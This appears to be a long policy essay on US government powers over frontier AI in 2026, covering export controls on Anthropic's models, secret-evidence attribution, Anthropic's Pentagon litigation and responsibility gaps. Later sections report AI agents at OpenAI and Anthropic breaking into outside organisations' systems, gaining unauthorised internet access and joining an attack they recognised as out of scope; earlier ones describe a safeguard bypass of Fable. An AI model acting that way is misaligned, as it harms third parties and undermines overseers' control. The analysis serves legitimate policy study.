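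The licence requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, apart from permanent residents. The requirement had no end date. The company reportedly had less than 90 minutes to comply, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

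The letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

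Commerce did not publicly explain its evidence. The fullest version of the government's case came from an unnamed official and from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the bypass had made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable.

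Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said these flaws were minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so the same standard would stop all new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

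Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger technical argument about this bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, and the government published no tests of its own. The government's wider worry was still reasonable. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and someone who found a much broader bypass of Fable's safeguards would get much of that ability.

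The government's practical reason, that federal systems were not ready for Fable, also differed from its legal reason, a foreign military intelligence risk. Unready systems would also be vulnerable to a criminal in Ohio using Fable. The two reasons are compatible, since foreign intelligence services are probably the attackers that worried officials most. But the regulation required a foreign military intelligence risk, and the letter cited one. This looks more like officials choosing a legal tool and then finding the foreign threat it required than like a foreign threat determining who took charge.

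In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Rozenshtein reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on models with comparable hacking abilities. This makes it understandable to suspect that officials acted out of spite, but doesn't prove it.

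### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fortune (2026) put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to significant new models, staff to help test them, and a large amount of computing power.

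The withdrawal letter cited three commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objected that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. (The law firm had represented a customer that sued over the shutdown.)

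Commerce gained considerable practical control in those 18 days. Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models ten days before the letter, but Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic's promises of early access are still formally voluntary, but they come with an explicit threat. Other developers presumably noticed. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and to the public on 9 July (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*).

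### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's legal authority was doubtful. Sending a model's weights abroad would be a fairly clear export of technology, but Fable's users never receive the weights. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back.

Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

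The government's best reply may be that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Giving them access would then be a bit like giving them the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review disputes this argument. Engineers can also reconstruct human-readable source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet under export rules, showing a foreigner that version in the United States is not an export.

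Another theory is that some answers count as technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. Rozenshtein considered this arguable and thought the legal framework as a whole plausible on its face. The theory would support controls on dangerous answers better than a ban on all answers, which would also cover harmless requests such as help with a cover letter.

It is harder to explain why a regulation about military intelligence in China, Russia and a few other countries became the basis for shutting out Canadians. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the department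 identifies an emerging technology.

No court ruled on these questions, so Commerce could make the same claim again. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the models were informational materials. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

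Using IEEPA would have been harder than sending the export letter. The president would have needed a suitable emergency, new or existing, and would have had to report to Congress and deal with the statute's exemption for information. The letter required none of this, and no one had to establish that a foreign spy had used Fable or tried to.

The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The published accounts mention no order to OpenAI like the one that had taken two models offline over possible foreign misuse, although one of the two models involved in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol, was by then on public sale. The cases differ in other ways, since OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for its test and the administration had no similar feud with the company. Still, the comparison suggests that officials can respond more strongly to the possibility of foreign misuse than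 to an actual intrusion with no foreign culprit.

### Powers with other triggers

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Reach over an American developer | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEPA | A threat substantially from abroad, and a declared emergency | President | Dealings that involve a foreign interest, but not information | One year, renewable indefinitely |
| Export-control letter | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce | Exports and, on Commerce's disputed reading, any foreigner's use of a model | None |
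| Defense Production Act | A national defence need, which can include protecting infrastructure | President, who can delegate | Priority for government orders, and access to records | Congress must periodically renew most of it |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Closure or control of wire communications facilities | Six months after the war or threat ends |

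The government can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without identifying a foreign culprit. The act lets it put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers and demand information about what industry can produce. Biden used the information power in his 2023 executive order on AI to make developers report on the training and safety tests of their largest models. Trump later cancelled the order, but that did not remove the power.

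After the hospital attack, a president could use the act no matter who was to blame, because its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The government could require an AI company to put the hospitals' recovery first, or to provide information about its models. It is much less clear that the act would let the government switch a model off, because its main purpose is to get companies to supply things.

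Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut AI systems down, but its condition is much harder to meet. Once the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, the government can close or take over facilities for wire communication. A lawyer could argue that this covers an AI data centre's network connections, though Congress wrote the section with telephones and telegraphs in mind. A separate part, on radio, also applies in disasters and other national emergencies. The president decides whether a threat of war exists, so the condition is less strict than it sounds, but proclaiming one would alarm allies and markets in a way that a letter to one company does not.

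The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would create a shutdown power without any of these foreign or wartime conditions. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack (Yona, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, 2026, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*). If it passed, officials who want a model offline would have less reason to look for a foreign threat.

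### How much the foreign element constrains

Most serious cyber incidents have some foreign connection. Even if a man in Ohio attacked hospitals alone, the ransom might pass through a cryptocurrency exchange in the Seychelles, or his AI agents might run on a Chinese open-weight model. Presidents have renewed the 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks every year, so the government may not have to declare a new one.

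IEEPA's foreign element limits what the government can do next. The Treasury could freeze the exchange's American assets, but not those of the man in Ohio. IEEPA also probably would not let a president shut down a model that an American company runs for American customers, unless officials treated a foreign shareholder's stake as enough of an interest. Section 1642 similarly lets Cyber Command act only on foreign networks.

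Export law constrains the government less because it deals with what might happen. Foreign spies might want any model that is good at hacking. Suppose the hospitals' supplier caused the outage by accident, using agents that an American developer had sold despite bad test results. Commerce could write to the developer the next morning and require a licence for every foreign user, on the grounds that a foreign intelligence service could use the same agents deliberately. It would not need to decide who had caused the outage.

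Americans lost access in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block or reroute their access. If AI developers can do the same, an order against foreigners would leave most American customers online, and Commerce would need some other law to reach them. But people would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

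## Can courts and legislatures check a finding based on secret evidence?

In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures and kept most of its evidence secret. The FBI was almost certainly right, but President Obama did not have to convince a court or Congress before imposing sanctions two weeks later. Courts and Congress can review such findings, but courts are much better at checking whether officials followed the right procedure than whether a secret finding is true, and members of Congress do not always read the evidence they are allowed to see.

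### The Sony attack

On 24 November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. They then leaked the studio's emails and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un.

The FBI's public case, issued on 19 December, was short. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, and it contained internet addresses that known North Korean systems had contacted. The tools also looked like those from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI said it had more evidence but could not share all of it without exposing sensitive sources.

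Many private experts, including Schneier, found this unconvincing. Hackers reuse one another's code, and an internet address may belong to a machine that someone else has taken over. The security firm Norse told the FBI that it suspected a former Sony employee.

Better evidence came out slowly. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said the hackers had sometimes failed to hide IP addresses that only North Koreans used. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it found there had convinced Obama. In September 2018 the Justice Department published a 179-page criminal complaint that traced the email accounts behind the attack to a North Korean programmer.

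The government had acted long before that. Obama signed the sanctions on 2 January 2015, a few days before Comey gave his extra details. In February, while outsiders were still arguing about whether the finding was true, the White House announced a new intelligence centre, partly because of the Sony attack, to combine different agencies' analysis of cyber threats.

### How much evidence a government should publish

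*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) argues that international law should require a government that publicly accuses another state of a cyberattack to publish at least enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. Governments could still decide for political reasons whether to make an accusation. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted any such rule.

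She also wanted to keep many attributors, including companies and universities, rather than give the job to one international body. The proposal depends on this, because published evidence is only useful if somebody outside the government can test it.

Disclosing evidence can expose sources. Once the *New York Times* had described the NSA's access, North Korea had good reason to look for it and shut it off. But a government could meet Eichensehr's standard without publishing its best evidence. In 2016 a group of security firms led by Novetta linked the Sony malware to a long-running hacking group. The firms could not name a state from technical evidence alone, but they thought their findings could support the FBI's conclusion.

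This would be harder for some AI attacks. If agents wrote new code for every intrusion, investigators would have less old malware to compare it with, and intercepted messages might be the only good evidence. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 would probably also fail the test, since outsiders could not check the link to the Chinese state. Eichensehr's rule would bind only governments, but she hoped it would influence companies too.

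International law has no settled standard of proof for attribution. A paper from NATO's cyber defence centre, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, found that the existing rules oddly require stronger proof for countermeasures than for force. A state that takes countermeasures against illegal conduct is not excused if it blames the wrong country, so in effect it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A state using force in self-defence needs only to have acted reasonably. The paper proposes reversing this, with a standard of "more likely than not" for countermeasures and "clear and convincing" evidence for force.

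That order makes more sense, since a mistaken military strike is usually worse than a mistaken countermeasure. But neither proposal would give anyone the power to stop a government that fell short. Domestic law has more force. Eichensehr noted that American prosecutors need probable cause for an indictment and the Treasury needs substantial evidence for sanctions. Both standards are far below what a criminal conviction requires.

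### What judges see

American judges often defer to the executive on national security, accepting its judgment rather than deciding the matter themselves. They can still check whether officials had legal authority, followed the required steps and gave a reason that the evidence supports.

The government may show classified evidence to the judge alone, in which case it counts but the other side cannot answer it. Or the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes the evidence from the case and sometimes ends the lawsuit.

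The Supreme Court recognised the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the justices accepted its claim of secrecy without reading the report. Relatives obtained the report decades later and found that it described missing heat shields and an unsafe aircraft but gave no details of the secret equipment. A developer whose model failed on a classified military network might benefit from the same privilege, even if the evidence mostly showed carelessness.

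Three later cases involved companies with foreign ties:

- **Ralls.** In 2012 Obama ordered this Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. The government had not shown Ralls its evidence. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against the government, held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified part and respond to it. The court did not review whether the wind farms were dangerous, and Ralls later settled.
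- **Kaspersky.** Congress banned the Russian company's software from federal systems in 2017. Press reports said Israeli spies had watched Russian hackers use it to search for American secrets. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on the public record and did not have to decide whether those reports were true. It was enough that Russia might exploit the software, with or without Kaspersky's help.
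- **TikTok.** In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating it in the United States. The government had submitted classified evidence that TikTok could not see. The justices said that they had relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed their refusal to consider the secret material.

None of these courts had to decide who had carried out an attack. Kaspersky and TikTok lost because the government only had to show a plausible future risk, and it could do that without secret evidence. Ralls won a better procedure, but the court did not rule on whether the danger was real.

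A procedural win may not remove the label. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, and shared its unclassified evidence before listing the company as a "Chinese military company". The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

Judges themselves occasionally guess who the culprit was. After hackers stole federal personnel records in 2015, employees had to show a real risk of harm before they could sue. Eichensehr recounts that the D.C. Circuit found a risk of identity theft, while a dissenting judge thought the thieves were probably foreign spies with little interest in credit card fraud.

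### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

The fullest recent test of deference on AI is Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon found that the company posed a risk, but did not accuse it or its model Claude of causing an attack or an accident.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services.

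Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Officials then had up to 180 days to remove Claude from Pentagon systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

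Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The courts' early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures in a 43-page ruling, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a similar pause in a four-page ruling. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

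Lin gave her final decision on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found the evidence slim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael had provided one instead.

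The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not dispute this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

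She also compared the finding with how officials had behaved. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By April the NSA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and that it had denied the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond its statute, which covers sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. Anthropic lost only on a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and on claims against some agencies. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

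The D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

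| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 supply chain act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was the notice fair? | No, it came too late | Yes, it came promptly, with a chance to respond afterwards |
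| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The judges split partly because they were applying different statutes, and "any person" is broader than "adversary". But they also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain.

The majority's best point was that a model refusing an order during a battle is a real problem for an army, even if its developer is entirely loyal. Lin's focus on sabotage did not fully answer this. The majority's examples were weaker. Lin found that one much-cited refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. Anthropic's chief executive had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the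 overseas operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how to read the statute. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes both readings in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, for whatever reason, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Henderson thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

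Henderson's argument seems stronger. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Frazier (2026) similarly argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court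 had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, attribution will matter less for military contracts. If an American model carried out the hospital attack, the Pentagon could argue that the model was a supply-chain risk whether a spy, a criminal or nobody had directed it, because motive would no longer matter. But the 2018 act covers only government purchasing, so the developer could keep its private customers.

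### What Congress sees

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but most see little intelligence in detail. The House and Senate intelligence committees get the fullest access. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can limit notice to the party leaders in each chamber and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee, eight people in all. Members who see a classified attribution usually cannot show it to an outside expert or explain in public why they doubt it.

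Congress has also delegated some of its influence. Eichensehr (2021), in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*, noted that congressional authorisations for certain military actions depend on attribution. Under section 1642, for example, Cyber Command does not need Congress to agree on the culprit before it acts.

The vote on the Iraq war shows that access may not help much either. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons. As they might with an attribution, legislators had to act on secret evidence about a foreign government. In the estimate, State Department analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. A public version released days before the vote left out most of this disagreement.

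Congress authorised the war about ten days after the classified estimate arrived. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary. In July 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The doubts had also been classified, which made the case for war look stronger.

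The same committee did better with Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The government's public evidence was thin at first. Banks (2017), in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, observed that even a technical report issued in December 2016 offered little forensic support for blaming Russia. The committee spent about three years examining the intelligence agencies' finding and the classified material behind it, and in April 2020 members of both parties endorsed the finding. The committee had staff who could read the evidence, and it did not face a vote the following week. But Congress had already passed section 1642 by the time the committee endorsed the finding.

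In Anthropic's case, Congress could have checked the finding much sooner. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell certain committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Lin found that Hegseth had sent six identical letters without that discussion. Congress did not ask for more information, and the omission came to light through Anthropic's lawsuit.

### Who would challenge a finding about the hospitals

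If the White House blamed a foreign intelligence service for the hospital attack and kept its intercepts secret, probably nobody would challenge the finding directly. The foreign service would not sue in an American court. The hospitals might dispute the finding with an insurer, but they would have little reason to sue the government over it. A developer that lost federal contracts because of a finding against its model would have a reason to sue and the money to do it. Officials may therefore find it safer to blame a foreigner than an American company.

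Even a company with a strong case can wait months for a final ruling. Anthropic got temporary protection in California within three weeks of suing, but the final ruling took more than five months. Commerce withdrew the June export-control letter after 18 days, before any court could rule.

Lin was able to reject the Pentagon's memorandum largely because Anthropic could read it and explain how its technology worked. The government had put the entire record on the public docket. If the government had relied instead on the NSA's classified tests of AI models, Lin might have read the results in private, but Anthropic could not have told her what was wrong with them.

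## Who takes charge when the AI model itself is blamed?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal agency publicly took charge. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and invited outside reviewers. The demands for evidence came mostly from state attorneys general. Security agencies had more influence over frontier AI by the autumn than a year earlier, but little of the increase seems to have come from this incident.

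A model cannot be held responsible for what it does, and its developers may not have known what it would do. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous system causes harm and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

### Control and foresight

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is to blame only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did. This test is fairly easy to apply to ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so they are responsible for how they use it, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects.

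Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that in a growing number of such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

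Today's AI models differ a little from the lift because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. But developers still cannot tell from the weights what a model will do. Agents can also pick up new behaviour from one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He considered the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less control the designers and the officer have, and nobody can punish a machine. An army could blame the officer anyway, but officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow thought it unethical to use such weapons, because a just war requires that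 someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

Tigard (2020) denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machines.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious. He accepts that gaps might exist but asks exactly when they would arise. In his main example, an engineer builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, makes no effort to reduce the risks, and sends it out, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have foreseen that particular accident. So a gap can arise only if everyone involved took reasonable care and meant no harm. This also answers the worry that gaps would encourage developers to be careless, because a careless developer is still to blame.

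His reply to Sparrow is less convincing. He is right that an autonomous weapon can spare civilians whether or not anyone is responsible for it. He also suggests that an army could show respect for the people it kills in other ways, such as building monuments, but a bereaved family would probably still want to know who was responsible. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) has a more practical answer. Many people are involved with a military AI system, and programmers and commanders each control part of what it does, so investigators should look at the whole chain of people before they conclude that nobody was in control.

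### A developer that knew the general risk

The Hugging Face intrusion is close to the kind of case Matthias and Königs disagree about. OpenAI did not know that its agents would attack that company, but it knew it had turned off the usual safeguards and told the agents to exploit software. Its staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier.

On Matthias's account, nobody is to blame for the attack, because nobody at OpenAI foresaw or controlled it. But in a footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly warning of its dangers. He called this "a different point", but it is the main one for OpenAI. A company can be to blame for carelessness even if it could not have predicted the specific harm, as a careless fireworks factory would be if it burned down a nearby house.

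OpenAI did try to isolate the test, so it doesn't quite match Königs's engineer either. The dispute is therefore about whether its precautions were good enough, given what its staff had seen. Resuming its tests two days after finding agents in control of an internal service looks careless, although OpenAI had taken the service offline. Königs has the stronger argument here, because the remaining question is an ordinary one about reasonable care.

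*AI Gone Rogue*, an alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) for the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes a similar problem at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access. The models may have mistaken the real systems for part of the test. Anthropic apparently knew less about the danger than OpenAI did, but a human mistake in setting up the test still makes it hard to argue that there is a responsibility gap.

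A true gap would exist only if a developer took every sensible precaution and still caused serious harm. This could well happen, but it would be hard to recognise because the developer would hold most of the evidence about its precautions.

Some philosophers also require that people want somebody to answer for the harm. Königs treats this condition as optional. It matters more for working out which institution gains power, because officials respond to public anger whether or not anyone deserves the blame.

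### Why prosecutors would struggle

A model is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it with a crime. They have to prove that a human, or a company through its employees, had a guilty state of mind. The law professor Matthew Tokson, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubted that courts were ready to find criminal intent in anything nonhuman. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, pointed out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face.

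The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes intentional acts, but one clause mentions recklessness. Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could plausibly use that clause against a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving the model some connection to the outside world. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

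This argument has a serious weakness. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the clause covers only a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and causes the damage as a result. Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents out of them.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubted that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company or individual "would have to be at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This is stricter than the usual American definition, which is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. Under the usual definition, the warnings that OpenAI's staff received in June and July would be important evidence. Prosecutors would still need to show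 that someone intended the access.

Calo expected the next company to have a weaker defence in a lawsuit. He said that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". If he is right, each incident narrows the responsibility gap for later developers.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to relax safeguards, including who approved it and the risk assessment, because a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same records would also show prosecutors what the company knew.

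The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a much simpler rule, under which courts would treat whatever an AI does as the act of the company deploying it. Where an offence requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI had it. METR found that agents recognised the attack was out of scope before joining it, and under this rule that finding could become evidence against OpenAI. The rule would close the gap, but it could also convict a company whose staff had done nothing wrong. Sparrow makes a similar objection to blaming the officer.

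Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now, but wanted lawmakers to consider how the law should handle such attacks. The company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). The published accounts do not mention any criminal charges.

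### The federal response after July 2026

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference that he wanted a flexible system for sharing information between companies and the government, one that could adapt after a breach. He said new regulation would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). CISA's acting director supported him at the same conference. The two agencies best placed to ask for new powers over AI developers were not publicly doing so.

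On the same day, officials described the planned voluntary reviews of new models to executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the officials were considering whether to include open-weight models later. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected to the administration's decision to keep the framework from the public, and a policy researcher filed a freedom of information request for it. The reviews alone could not have prevented the July attack, because they cover models before release and most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

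Members of Congress reacted more strongly. Two had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act by 29 July, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Ted Cruz on Capitol Hill. The bill's shutdown power would greatly strengthen the Department of Homeland Security, but the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have been catastrophic enough to trigger it.

That left the investigation to OpenAI and the reviewers it invited, and later to the state attorneys general, who responded more slowly than the White House but could compel answers.

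### The Super Intelligence Force

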